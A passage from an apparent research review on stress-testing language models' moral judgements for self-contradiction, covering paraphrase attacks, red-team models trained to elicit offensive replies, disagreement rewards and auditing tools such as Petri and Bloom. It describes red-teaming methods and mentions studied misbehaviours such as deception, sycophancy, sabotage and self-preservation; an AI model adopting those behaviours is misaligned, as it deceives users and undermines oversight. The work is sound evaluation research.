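The other comparison is closer to a normative judgement. The model under test was a classifier that read the facts of a European Court of Human Rights case and predicted whether the European Convention on Human Rights had been violated. A small language model trained on legal text encoded each fact separately, and an attention layer then weighed the facts against each other. The classifier was correct in 81.6% of test cases.

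Fluri and colleagues took 500 cases. In the random condition, they picked ten facts from each case and had GPT-3.5-turbo write three paraphrases of each fact. This gave 30 altered versions of each case, each with one paraphrased fact. In the white-box condition, they paraphrased only the fact with the largest attention weight, again in three ways. They checked the paraphrases by hand.

Paraphrasing a random fact rarely changed the decision, and did so only when the original predicted probability was close to 50%. Paraphrasing the most-attended fact flipped 50% of the "no violation" predictions and 7% of the "violation" predictions. In this very modest search, the program used the attention weights once to choose a fact and never used the classifier's answers to improve the wording, so choosing where to make the change was apparently enough to flip these predictions.

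However, the two conditions also differed in which facts could be chosen. In the random condition, the researchers excluded short facts and the opening fact of each case. Opening facts are nearly identical across cases, and the researchers wanted to avoid inputs unlike the training data. They mention no such exclusion for the most-attended fact, so some of the extra flips could come from paraphrased openings unlike those the classifier was trained on.

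Fluri and colleagues read the difference between 50% and 7% as a strong bias towards predicting violations. Alternatively, the classifier may have leaned towards "violation" whenever a fact sounded unlike ordinary court prose, and GPT-3.5-turbo's paraphrases may have sounded that way. As a control, researchers could take a fact that has a small attention weight, paraphrase it in the same style, and check whether the prediction moves in the same direction.

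Targeting the most important fact also makes mistakes in the paraphrase more serious. In the locker story, a mistake in describing the corridor would probably do no harm. But the verdict depends most on the phrase "without asking", and a program might change the case by rewriting it as "without permission". A white-box search targets such phrases, so it should find more real violations and more false ones. Hand-checking reduces this risk in the human-rights experiment, but it matters more for the white-box search than in the random condition.

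### Moral questions in current language models

Tennant and colleagues (2026) wrote that researchers had rarely applied adversarial techniques to reasoning about values and what ought to be done. They named one notable exception, *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026), which gave language models dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake will cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models, which included Gemini 3 Flash and open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, had to recommend either the honest or the deceptive option.

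Yuan and colleagues paraphrased the dilemmas, asked again with new random samples, and added random noise to the numbers inside the open models, without optimising any of these changes. Under all three treatments, recommendations to deceive flipped far more often than recommendations to be honest. Some of this difference is expected because the models preferred honesty about 80% of the time when they answered without reasoning. If a model had an 80% chance of choosing honesty in every dilemma, asking again would reverse 20% of its honest answers and 80% of its deceptive ones. Yuan and colleagues also found that, during reasoning, models switched sooner after leaning towards deception than after leaning towards honesty, and they take this as further evidence that deceptive answers are less stable.

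Given these results, a search could start with seeds on which the model gives its less usual verdict, since these are likely to flip more easily. A tester could also use the adjustable cost, raising the value of the stolen property in the locker case until the model is evenly divided and then looking for harmless changes that flip the verdict. Such a search would find flips quickly, but they would be in close cases, where chance produces the most false violations and either verdict may be reasonable.

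The study also gives a reason to doubt that testers could find cases with a white-box search on an open model and reuse them on a commercial one. For each model, Yuan and colleagues listed the dilemmas in which reasoning changed the recommendation from deceptive to honest. On average, only 17% of the dilemmas in any two models' combined lists appeared in both. If flips caused by harmless rewording are equally specific to each model, most cases found on one model will not transfer to another.

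Other researchers have optimised moral or value questions for different purposes. *Raising the Bar* (2024) builds on adaptive testing, in which a program chooses each question according to the earlier answers. The standard rule picks the question with the largest value of

$$c^2 \, p(1 - p),$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the model's answer agrees with human values, and $c$ reflects how sharply the question separates better models from worse ones. For a given $c$, this is largest at $p = 0.5$. The aim is to measure agreement with human values in few questions. *AdAEM* generates questions adaptively to bring out differences between the values of different models. Neither method looks for a model that contradicts itself.

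The closest thing to a guided search for moral inconsistency is *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which alters simulated crashes and checks the driving system's behaviour against four moral relations. One requires the same manoeuvre when only a pedestrian's age, sex or skin tone changes. Another requires a lower probability of hitting a person than of hitting an animal. When a scenario satisfies the relations, the program uses the observations from that run to guide the next alteration.

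Tang and colleagues describe two violations. With an adult ahead and a child in the left lane, the system tended to hit the child, and in another scenario it hit a pedestrian instead of a boar. The evidence for inconsistency is weak. A system that always swerved left would also hit the child, and Tang and colleagues report no run with the adult and child swapped. The boar case needs repeated runs because the relation concerns probabilities. They also don't compare the guided mutations with random ones.

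No published study appears to compare optimised with random search on moral cases in language models. The experiment would not be difficult. Both methods could start from the same locker stories, with the same permitted changes and 10,000 queries each. The researchers would retest the inconsistencies on new answers and group near-copies together. People who didn't know which method had produced a case would then judge whether its facts still matched the seed's. Without that check, an optimiser could appear to find more inconsistencies only because it produced more cases with altered facts that the equivalence score failed to detect.

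## Using language models to write and adapt the tests

A genetic search can only recombine changes that a tester has listed. A language model can reach cases that nobody listed, because it can write a new story about a locker or about something else entirely. Researchers call a language model a red-team model when they prompt or train it to write cases on which a target fails. Most red-team models so far search for harmful output, but searching for inconsistency requires a different reward.

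### Four ways of writing cases

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, set up a pipeline in which a red-team model writes a question, the target model answers it, and a classifier estimates the probability $r$ that the answer is offensive. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. Gopher also served as the red-team model, and the classifier was a smaller version of it. The researchers compared four ways of producing the questions.

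Zero-shot generation needs no examples. The researchers gave Gopher the heading "List of questions to ask someone" and the number 1, and let it continue the list. Gopher wrote 500,000 questions this way, and the chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%.

Few-shot generation puts five of these questions into the list before Gopher adds another. A program draws the five at random, with a probability proportional to $e^{r/0.1}$, which favours questions that got offensive replies. A question with an $r$ of 0.9 is $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely to be drawn as one with an $r$ of 0.5. This method got offensive replies more often than zero-shot generation did, and its questions were about as varied.

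Supervised learning changes the red-team model itself. The researchers trained the model on the zero-shot questions that had worked, using a single pass to preserve variety. The trained model succeeded about as often as few-shot generation, but its questions were less varied.

In reinforcement learning, the red-team model writes a question, receives a reward that rises with $r$, and becomes more likely to write questions like those that earned high rewards. In its strongest setting, this method got offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

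A thousand questions from that model would produce over 400 offensive replies, compared with about 37 from zero-shot generation. But many of the 400 would reveal the same problem, so a developer might learn more from the 37.

### Rewarding disagreement

To find an inconsistency, the red-team model has to write a pair of cases or a whole family, and the reward has to depend on how the answers compare. If $f(x)$ is again the share of the target's answers that call the act in case $x$ wrong, a suitable reward for a pair that should receive the same verdict is

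$$R(x, x') = V(x, x') \, |f(x) - f(x')|,$$

where $V$ is 1 if a separate check accepts the two cases as equivalent and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the red-team model writes two versions of the locker story, and the target condemns the search in 30% of its answers to one and 80% of its answers to the other. The reward is 0.5. Without $V$, the red-team model would soon learn to write invalid pairs.

All four methods can use this reward. For few-shot generation, the program would put earlier violations into the prompt as pairs, to show the red-team model what changed between the two texts. Testing pairs takes many more answers, though. Perez and colleagues needed one answer to each of their 500,000 questions, while the same number of pairs, with ten answers to each case, would need 10 million.

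As in optimisation, the tester can avoid the equivalence check by using a fixed rule to derive the variant from the seed. But this rules out paraphrasing, where a language model's ability to rewrite text would be most useful.

Nobody appears to have published a red-team model trained with disagreement as the reward. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) comes fairly close, because it trains a model to pursue whatever goal its prompt describes in plain language. Another language model writes scoring guidelines for each goal, and a judge model applies them. A tester could describe the goal as "the target gives opposite verdicts on two equivalent cases", but the judge would then have to read the answers to both cases together.

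An older experiment by Perez and colleagues is closer to a consistency test, although they designed it to measure bias. Gopher continued a list of "groups that should be treated with equal respect" until it had named 10,000 groups. It also wrote 100,000 question templates with a slot for the group. A program inserted the groups into the templates and measured how often the chatbot replied offensively about each group. The questions were the same for every group, so this is a symmetry test in which a language model generated the groups to be swapped. The rates varied widely. For example, the chatbot was often offensive about white men and favourable about Jainist people, which the researchers attribute to the wording of the chatbot's prompt.

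This use of a red-team model addresses the main weakness of a recipe, which can vary only the features that someone has thought of. For the locker case, the prompt could be "List of details that make no difference to whether a workplace search is wrong". The model might suggest the colour of the locker, the day of the week and the employee's years of service. A person would then have to review the list, because some people think long service earns an employee more trust. Gopher's list had similar problems. It included "Gnomes", "people who like brunch" and "Jews and Gentiles", the last of which covers everyone. But reviewing a list of features takes far less work than reviewing every case made from it.

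### Why training settles on one trick

Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward per case. If one kind of pair earns slightly more than the others, the way to maximise the average is to write nothing else. Perez and colleagues tried to prevent this with a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. When the objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times this penalty (measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the best possible red-team model writes each case $x$ with probability

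$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x) \, e^{R(x)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. Suppose the original model is equally likely to write three kinds of pair for the locker story, which earn average rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The table gives the share of each kind after training.

| Penalty | Report moved first (0.6) | "Supervisor" for "manager" (0.5) | Narrator changed (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
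| Strong ($\beta = 0.5$) | 40.2% | 32.9% | 26.9% |
| Weak ($\beta = 0.05$) | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |

With the weak penalty, a modest difference in reward almost eliminates two of the three kinds. Real training can narrow even faster, because the red-team model starts repeating an early success before trying the alternatives.

One remedy is to pay for variety directly. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the usual objective gives the red-team model no reason to look for new cases, and adds two terms to it:

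$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[R - \beta D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big].$$

The term with $\lambda_E$ is an entropy bonus, which is larger for cases that the red-team model was unlikely to write and so discourages the model from becoming predictable. Each $B_i$ is a novelty reward, which shrinks as similar cases accumulate. If a new kind of pair gets a novelty reward of 0.3, the first pair that moves the theft report gets 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 in total. After many such pairs the novelty reward is gone and the next one gets only 0.6, so the model gets more reward by switching to pairs that change the narrator, the first of which gets 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

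The tester has to decide what counts as new. If the tester measures novelty by wording, the red-team model can earn the novelty bonus by moving the same trick from a locker to a desk and then to a glove compartment. For consistency tests, it makes more sense to measure novelty by comparing the changes from seed to variant than by comparing the stories.

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another attempted remedy, which rewards attacks that differ from earlier ones. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking the distribution of attacks as well as their success rate, partly because a model that learns repeatedly from a narrow set of outputs can stop producing the rare ones. Perez and colleagues examined the distribution afterwards by sorting the 18,444 successful zero-shot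 questions into 100 clusters by the meaning of their words. One cluster contained questions about what the chatbot would do if there were no consequences.

### A grid of relations and moral domains

Quality-diversity search prevents one trick from displacing the rest. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* notes its use in an earlier method called Rainbow Teaming. The tester divides the possible cases into a grid, and the program keeps only the best case found so far in each cell, so a new case competes only with the one already in its cell.

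For normative judgements, the rows could be consistency relations and the columns moral domains. In this invented example, each number is the gap between the two rates of "wrong" answers for the best pair found in that cell after some hours of searching. For negation, the program reverses the answers to the negated question before calculating the gap.

| Relation | Privacy | Honesty | Fairness | Loyalty |
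|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Empty |
| Negation | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Option order | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Person swapped | 0.1 | Empty | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The search repeats the following steps:

1. Pick an occupied cell at random, such as option order and privacy. It holds the locker case with the options "open" and "leave closed" in both orders.
2. Pick a cell to aim for, such as option order and honesty.
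3. Ask the red-team model to rewrite the pair for the new cell. It might write about an employee who knows that a colleague left early, with the options "tell the manager" and "say nothing".
4. Check that the pair is valid and belongs in that cell, then query the target.
5. Keep the new pair if its gap is larger than that of the cell's occupant. If the gap is 0.5, the new pair replaces the old one, which had 0.4.

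The new pair enters the grid even though the locker pair scored 0.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have given the red-team model an incentive to keep writing about lockers. The intermediate finds are also useful starting points, because a trick that works in one domain may work in another once rewritten.

The finished grid also helps with diagnosis. In the example, the gaps for option order are large in every domain, which suggests that the target generally tends to choose by position. The gap for swapped people is large only under fairness, so a tester might look there for a problem with how the target treats particular groups.

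A grid also keeps apart relations that differ in how safe they are, so their pairs never compete with each other. In a single ranking, disputable pairs with large gaps, such as some that swap people of different ages, could push out sound pairs with smaller gaps.

A pair with a lucky score could stay in its cell indefinitely even when the program tests better pairs, so it should collect new answers to the occupant whenever a challenger appears. With 100 challengers per cell and ten answers to each of four cases (two in the challenger and two in the occupant), this takes 64,000 queries for the 16 cells. Adding five story lengths as another dimension would raise the totals to 80 cells and 320,000 queries.

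An empty cell may mean that the target is consistent there or that the red-team model failed to write a valid pair. The grid also ensures variety only along the dimensions the tester chose. For example, if the target's verdict depends on whether the story mentions money, the grid won't show this unless the tester included it as a dimension.

### Conversations that respond to the target

A red-team model can also read the target's reply and decide what to ask next. Perez and colleagues used each of several methods to generate 4,000 conversations of up to eight messages per side. With every adversarial method, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. The chatbot was also more likely to be offensive if all its earlier replies had been offensive. The researchers conclude that offensive replies lead to more offensive replies. This is plausible, but some conversations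 may have been about nastier subjects from the start, which would produce the same correlation.

Conversation is useful for consistency tests mainly because the target gives reasons. Suppose it approves of the locker search "because the locker belongs to the company". A red-team model can turn that reason into a new test by asking about a manager who reads the private messages on a company phone. If ownership is enough, the target should approve of this too. A fixed recipe couldn't contain this test, because the relation it checks comes from the target's own answer. A violation here is weaker evidence than a flip between paraphrases, because the target may have had other reasons it didn't give. A careful red-team model would first ask the target whether ownership alone is enough.

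The target's context also includes its earlier answers in the conversation. It may repeat a verdict to stay consistent with them, or change it because the user seems dissatisfied. Contradictions within one conversation are therefore a different finding from contradictions between separate conversations. Users who each ask once will encounter contradictions between conversations, and a tester can find these only by starting a new conversation for each case.

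Adaptive conversations are hard to compare. If the red-team model reacts freely to two slightly different replies, the two conversations may soon contain different facts, so their final verdicts no longer have to match. A better design runs one conversation up to a chosen point, copies it, and changes a single message in the copy. The red-team model can adapt freely before the split, but afterwards both conversations must receive the same questions.

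The conversations in *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing* are not adaptive in this sense, because Jamshidi and colleagues chose the pressure for each round at random, regardless of the target's replies. Their scores also reveal little about consistency. The main index starts at 1, subtracts points for toxic wording and for matches with 24 patterns of unsafe advice, and adds points for phrases that express refusal. A target that refused to discuss the locker search would score higher than one that gave sensible advice. If a model refused everything, its scores would hardly change, so their measure of drift, the distance between the scores in successive rounds, would stay close to zero. This undermines Jamshidi and colleagues' reply that changes over the conversation would expose such a model.

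The published results also conflict. One table gives mean robustness as 0.62 for Meta's Llama-3-8B, 0.48 for DeepSeek-v3 and 0.46 for GPT-4o. Another gives robustness after stress as 0.54, 0.68 and 0.93 for the same models in that order, which reverses the ranking. Several other tables have symbols where the numbers should be. The study's design for applying pressure over several rounds is useful, but it's hard to draw conclusions about the three models from its results.

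### Disagreement between models and within one model

In *ASSERT*, Mei, Levy and Wang (2023) generated equivalent, related and adversarial versions of questions about users' physical safety. They found that a model's accuracy could differ by up to 11 percentage points among related scenarios. This is evidence about a single model's stability, but it relies on an answer key, which moral cases usually lack. Differences in accuracy can also hide flips between paired cases. If a model answers 90% of the cases correctly in each of two matched sets, the difference is zero, but it could still get one case right and the other wrong in up to 20% of the pairs.

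In a much larger project, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) measured disagreement between models. They drew 150,000 pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as honesty or efficiency, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. For each conflict, they also generated two versions in which the user clearly favours one side. After removing refusals and incomplete texts, they had over 410,000 scenarios.

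Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to each scenario. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus described seven strategies, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and matched each response to one of them. The twelve scores have a standard deviation for each of the scenario's two values, and disagreement is the larger of the two. If six models score 2 and six score 5, the standard deviation is 1.5, which is the threshold for high disagreement. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial divergence across most models.

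Disagreement among the twelve models does not show that any of them is inconsistent with itself. If one model always put privacy first and another always put company property first, they would disagree about every locker search, but each would be consistent. Conversely, if all twelve approved of the search in one wording and condemned it in another, each would be inconsistent even though they agreed with one another on both wordings. A tester could use the data to check self-consistency by comparing a single model's answers to the neutral version and the two slanted ones, but Zhang and colleagues used the slanted versions to make the scenarios harder.

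Their results may still help a search choose its seeds. OpenAI publishes a specification that describes how its models should behave. When three judge models checked five OpenAI models against it, a majority flagged all five in 9.7% of the scenarios with high disagreement, compared with 0.7% of those with low disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that principles in the specification conflict in some of these scenarios. If the specification doesn't settle a case, a single model's verdict might also depend on the wording, although nobody seems to have tested this. The size of the effect depends heavily on the judges, who agreed with each other only 68% to 77% of the time. If one judge's flag is enough, the 9.7% rises to 49.4%.

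The researchers also removed near-duplicates by choosing scenarios far apart in meaning, giving extra weight to those that caused more disagreement. A consistency tester could do the same with seeds, but not with the cases within a family, which are meant to be near-duplicates.

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates adaptive conversations. An "auditor" model simulates a situation and talks to the target over several turns, and a judge model scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception and flattery. Anthropic has used it in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Petri compares models by how often and how badly they misbehave, but it doesn't measure whether two models disagree on a case or whether one contradicts itself. However, an unofficial overview, *Petri*, describes an auditor that can return to an earlier point in a conversation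 and try another direction. This is most of what a tester needs to compare two branches of a conversation, provided that the judge reads both. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the situations more realistic, so that targets are less likely to recognise a test.

Bloom is more focused. The researcher names one behaviour, and the tool generates scenarios and measures how often and how severely it occurs. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 16 models and four behaviours. Storyboard18's *Anthropic launches Bloom to study real-world AI behaviour* lists these as delusional sycophancy, long-running sabotage under instructions, self-preservation and bias in the model's own favour. The last is related to symmetry, since a model that favours itself may be treating like cases differently. Self-contradiction in general is not among the four. A researcher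 could name it as the behaviour to test, but would need matched pairs of scenarios and a judge that sees both answers.

### Blind spots that the models share

Perez and colleagues used Gopher as both the red-team model and the target. They regard this as an advantage because they expect a large overlap between the problems a model has and the problems it can find. In one example, the red-team model asked for a particular organisation's email address, which the target had memorised. The same could hold for moral judgements. In Yuan and colleagues' study of honesty, different models changed their recommendations on largely different dilemmas, so a red-team model from another developer might test the wrong dilemmas.

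The argument applies to writing cases but not to checking them. Suppose the target approves of searching "the company's locker" and condemns searching "her locker", when the rest of the story makes clear that it is the same locker. If a model of the same lineage decides whether the two versions are equivalent, it may be misled by the same word and reject the pair, which would discard a real violation. It seems best to let a model related to the target write some of the cases, and to have people or an unrelated model check them.

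Researchers often give one model more than one of these roles. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* tried the target itself as the judge during training. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the three models that wrote the scenarios were also among the twelve tested. The researchers used three writer models because they had noticed that each favoured certain topics, but two of the three were Claude models. They also say that scenarios with real biological or chemical risks are underrepresented because of the writer models' refusals.

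*Consistency Is Not Validity* illustrates the danger of relying on a single model's judgements. It trained a small Gemma model on the model's own pairwise comparisons of arguments it had generated about moral dilemmas. The model's answers became more decisive and more consistent, but its moral judgement did not improve. A red-team model that tends to make the same judgements as the target could likewise approve the target's answers because they match its own, whether or not they are right.

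A tester can estimate how much a search has missed by running two red-team models separately, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one model finds 60 distinct weaknesses, the other finds 50, and 30 appear in both lists. If the two searches are independent, the estimated total is

$$\frac{60 \times 50}{30} = 100.$$

Together the two models have found 80 weaknesses, so about 20 remain. But if the models share blind spots, their lists will overlap more. With 45 weaknesses in common, the estimated total falls to about 67, of which they have found 65. The search then looks almost complete, though it may have missed a great deal. Adding cases written by people helps, because people are less likely to overlook the same things as the models.

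## How much more search finds than hand-written tests

A search could find more than hand-written tests by producing more violations for the same effort, finding more kinds of violation, or finding more of the contradictions that affect real users who ask the model for advice. A program that flips the locker verdict 500 times by moving the theft report does well by the first standard, but it has found only one kind of violation, and perhaps one that few users encounter.

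To compare effort, a tester gives search and hand-written tests the same number of queries, as in the chess experiment, and counts the violations that recur on retesting. To compare variety, the tester groups the violations by the change that caused them and counts the groups. To measure the effect on users, the tester checks how often the violations occur in a sample of real questions. No published study appears to have made all three comparisons for normative judgements, and much of the evidence comes from other tasks.

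### More failures for the same effort

The most direct comparison with human test-writing predates ChatGPT. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, a tool that combines a language model with a human reviewer. In each round, GPT-3 takes about seven existing tests as input and generates 25 to 150 new ones. A program runs these on the target model and sorts them by how badly it fails. The person reviews the top few and keeps the valid ones as examples for the next round.

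Ten experts tried to make a sentiment classifier and a text-completion model fail, with eight minutes for each task. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, a tool for writing tests from templates. In a second experiment, 24 people without technical training looked for acceptable political statements that a toxicity filter wrongly flagged. They found about ten times as many of these errors with AdaTest as with a tool that only showed them the filter's score as they typed. They always used AdaTest second, so practice may have helped. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for at most a 2.5-fold gain, which would leave AdaTest a fourfold advantage.

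These are rates per minute of a person's time. AdaTest could do worse per query, because it runs up to 150 tests for every handful that the person reads. With ten answers to each wording, 150 pairs of moral cases would take 3,000 queries per round. The person also has to judge whether each test is valid, which is quick for "I really like this place" but slower for two versions of the locker story. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes a later version of the tool that lets the person answer "Not sure", which testers of moral judgements would probably do often.

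Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested moral judgements in *ALI-Agent*. GPT-4 turns a description of misconduct into a realistic scenario. If the model being tested condemns the conduct, GPT-4 reads the reply and rewrites the scenario to make the wrongdoing less obvious. On items from ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios with human labels, GPT-4 as the tested model approved of 2.0% of the original misconduct and 27.5% of the misconduct in the adaptive test. The average for ten models rose from 19.1% to 37.0%.

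Part of this rise comes from having more attempts. Zheng and colleagues count an item as a failure if any version of it succeeds. If a model had an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving each version, six versions would produce a failure rate of 26%. Adaptation was also not always necessary. A simpler method that uses evasive sentences averaged 33.5%, and it beat the adaptive method on Google's Gemini Pro by 32.5% to 20.0%.

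ALI-Agent also searches for misconduct that a model misjudges, not for contradictions. A model that condemns the original scenario and approves the rewrite is inconsistent only if both describe the same conduct, and some rewrites add an excuse. Three people unanimously rated over 85% of 200 sampled scenarios as high quality, but a scenario can be high quality without being equivalent to the original.

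Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often compare red-teaming success rates that measure different things, such as "failed at least once in several attempts" and "failed on the only attempt". A fair comparison would give the hand-written cases as many attempts as the search, or report failures per query for both.

### More kinds of failure

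Case studies of AdaTest suggest that it helps users find more varied errors, but the studies are small. In one, a bilingual user looked for gender errors in translations from English to Portuguese. Without AdaTest, the user combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, all about relatives and professions, and found four errors. With AdaTest, the user found 32 errors, covering 30 subjects and 27 predicates.

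AdaTest also found failures in areas that earlier tests had covered. The sentiment classifier had error rates of 0% to 4% on one set of hand-written tests. Ribeiro and Lundberg's participants then found that it rated "I really liked this place" as positive but "I really like this place" as neutral. Another team had checked that its program for spotting tasks in emails treated people's names alike, but hadn't thought to try pronouns. The program failed when "I" replaced "Karen" in "Karen will implement the feature". The requirement to treat both sentences alike is a consistency relation, although not a moral one.

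Counting kinds of failure requires a measure of coverage, which is how much of the range of possible cases and failure types the tests reach. The simplest measure is the share of cells filled in a grid of relations and moral domains. *AdaT²* (2026), which tests customer-service agents for airlines, shops and banks, counts how many explicit policy boundaries valid tests reach and checks whether they reach both sides of each. If a company allowed locker searches only in front of a witness, a tester would need one case with a witness and one without. This works for written policies, but no one has a complete list of moral distinctions, so a tester with full coverage would have covered only the distinctions on their own list.

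A statistical measure avoids the need for a complete list. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, estimate the probability that the next case will reveal a type of failure nobody has seen yet. Statisticians call this the missing mass. The classic Good–Turing estimate is

$$\text{missing mass} \approx \frac{N_1}{n},$$

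where $n$ is the number of cases and $N_1$ is the number of failure types that have appeared exactly once. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 real moral questions at random, makes one variant of each, and finds 20 types of violation, six of them only once. The estimated chance that the next question reveals a new type is 0.6%.

The estimate works because types that appear only once suggest that others were narrowly missed. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts how Efron and Thisted applied similar reasoning to Shakespeare. His known works contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 occur only once, so he probably knew many more that he never used.

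A tester who recalculates the estimate after every case and stops when it looks low will tend to stop when chance has made it too low. Li and colleagues construct an upper bound that holds simultaneously for all stopping times, with a probability the tester chooses. They tried it on records of coding agents, not on moral judgements. Their method also lets the tester decide what counts as a new type, for example any failure that the existing fixes would not prevent. "Supervisor" and "boss" would belong to one type if the same fix worked for both.

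Any such estimate applies only to the source of its test cases. Conventional software testers usually want to cover all possible inputs evenly, while Li and colleagues want to cover what users will do. A low missing mass on a search program's own variants of the locker story doesn't mean that users will meet few new failures.

### What a small set can establish

Suppose that a model contradicts itself on a share $r$ of all pairs of some kind. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen pairs reveal no contradiction is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound on the true rate:

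$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation is good for all but the smallest sets. The table also gives the exact bound when one pair fails.

| Pairs tested | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Ten pairs can therefore detect a model that contradicts itself most of the time, but they can't show that contradictions are rare. Even if a type of change flipped 24.3% of verdicts, as changes of viewpoint did in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, ten pairs would show no flips about 6% of the time.

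*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five models with their reasoning mode off ("instant") and on ("thinking") across 100 scenarios, including ten paraphrase pairs. Qwen3.5-397B gave matching verdicts on all ten pairs in both modes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 matched on ten pairs in instant mode and nine in thinking mode, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash matched on nine in both.

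Madur's data don't justify rejecting the hypothesis that changes of wording produce "non-trivial verdict flips". Madur rejects it and concludes that the models are highly robust to paraphrase, but one flip in ten is a 10% rate, which is hardly trivial, and the true rate could be as high as 39%. Madur acknowledges the wide margins of error, roughly 20 percentage points either way. The flips may also be due to chance, since a model's verdict varied between three identical runs on up to seven of the 100 scenarios.

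Pooling the results gives six flips in 100 comparisons but adds no new pairs, because all five models saw the same ten in both modes. The pooled rate is therefore less precise than a rate from 100 different pairs would be. Madur wrote the pairs alone, by changing specified elements of a base scenario, and no independent panel checked them. The bounds in the table assume a random sample, so for a hand-written set they apply at best to the pairs its author would tend to write.

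The same study tested ten sets of three scenarios that differed in a personal characteristic, such as race, religion or criminal history. A set counted as inconsistent if one verdict differed from the others. With reasoning on, the number of inconsistent sets fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen, and stayed at one for Claude and Gemini. Madur calls this a substantial reduction and suggests turning reasoning on where fairness matters.

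That advice may be right, but the evidence for it is a net change of four results out of 50. If only four results changed, and each was equally likely to change in either direction, all four would favour thinking one time in sixteen. The models were also tested on the same ten scenarios, so the changes are not independent. Some of the characteristics, such as criminal history, might reasonably affect a verdict.

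One larger test, in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, reverses the order of options in 587 clear and 680 ambiguous moral scenarios. Finding no flips in the 680 ambiguous scenarios would put the upper bound on the flip rate at about 0.4%, but only for reversing options in similar scenarios. The paper also uses 1,391 everyday advice posts, which are closer to what users bring, but it uses them to measure flattery and related faults rather than flips.

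### From search results to ordinary use

The failure rate in a search mostly reflects where the program looked. If the program records how likely it was to try each case, and the tester knows how often users bring such cases, a weighted average can correct for this. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used the method, called importance weighting, on simulated cars and robots. In the present setting, the estimated rate in use is

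$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{u(x_t)}{q(x_t)} \, c(x_t),$$

where $u(x)$ is the probability of case $x$ among users, $q(x)$ is its probability in the search, and $c(x)$ is 1 if the case produces a violation and 0 if it doesn't. A case that the search tries far more often than users do gets a small weight.

Suppose the program learns that the target's verdict often flips when the locker story reads like a police report, so it uses that style in 800 of 1,000 cases.

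| | Police-report style | Other styles |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users' questions | 2% | 98% |
| Share of the search | 80% | 20% |
| Weight | 0.025 | 4.9 |
| Flips found | 400 of 800 | 2 of 200 |
| Weighted flips | 10 | 9.8 |

The failure rate in the search is 40%, but the estimated rate in use is (10 + 9.8) / 1,000, or about 2%. Almost half of this estimate comes from two flips. If there had been four, the estimate would have been about 3%. The method also requires the search to have some chance of trying every case where users could meet a failure. If the program had dropped the other styles completely, the estimate would have missed about half of the failures.

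Testers rarely know $u(x)$. Companies keep most conversations private, usage changes over time, and almost every real story is unique, so its exact probability means little. For an adaptive search, $q(x)$ can be hard to calculate too. Contradictions are harder still because they involve pairs, and one user seldom asks about the same case twice, so the tester might have to estimate how often two users bring the same dilemma in different words. Estimating the shares of a few broad categories, as in the table, is more realistic, but it assumes that the search's cases in each category resemble the users' cases.

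A small test can miss failures that appear only in heavy use, even if it samples real questions. To forecast such failures, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability that each question elicits a bad answer, instead of recording one answer as good or bad, and extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities. Their main method assumes that the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

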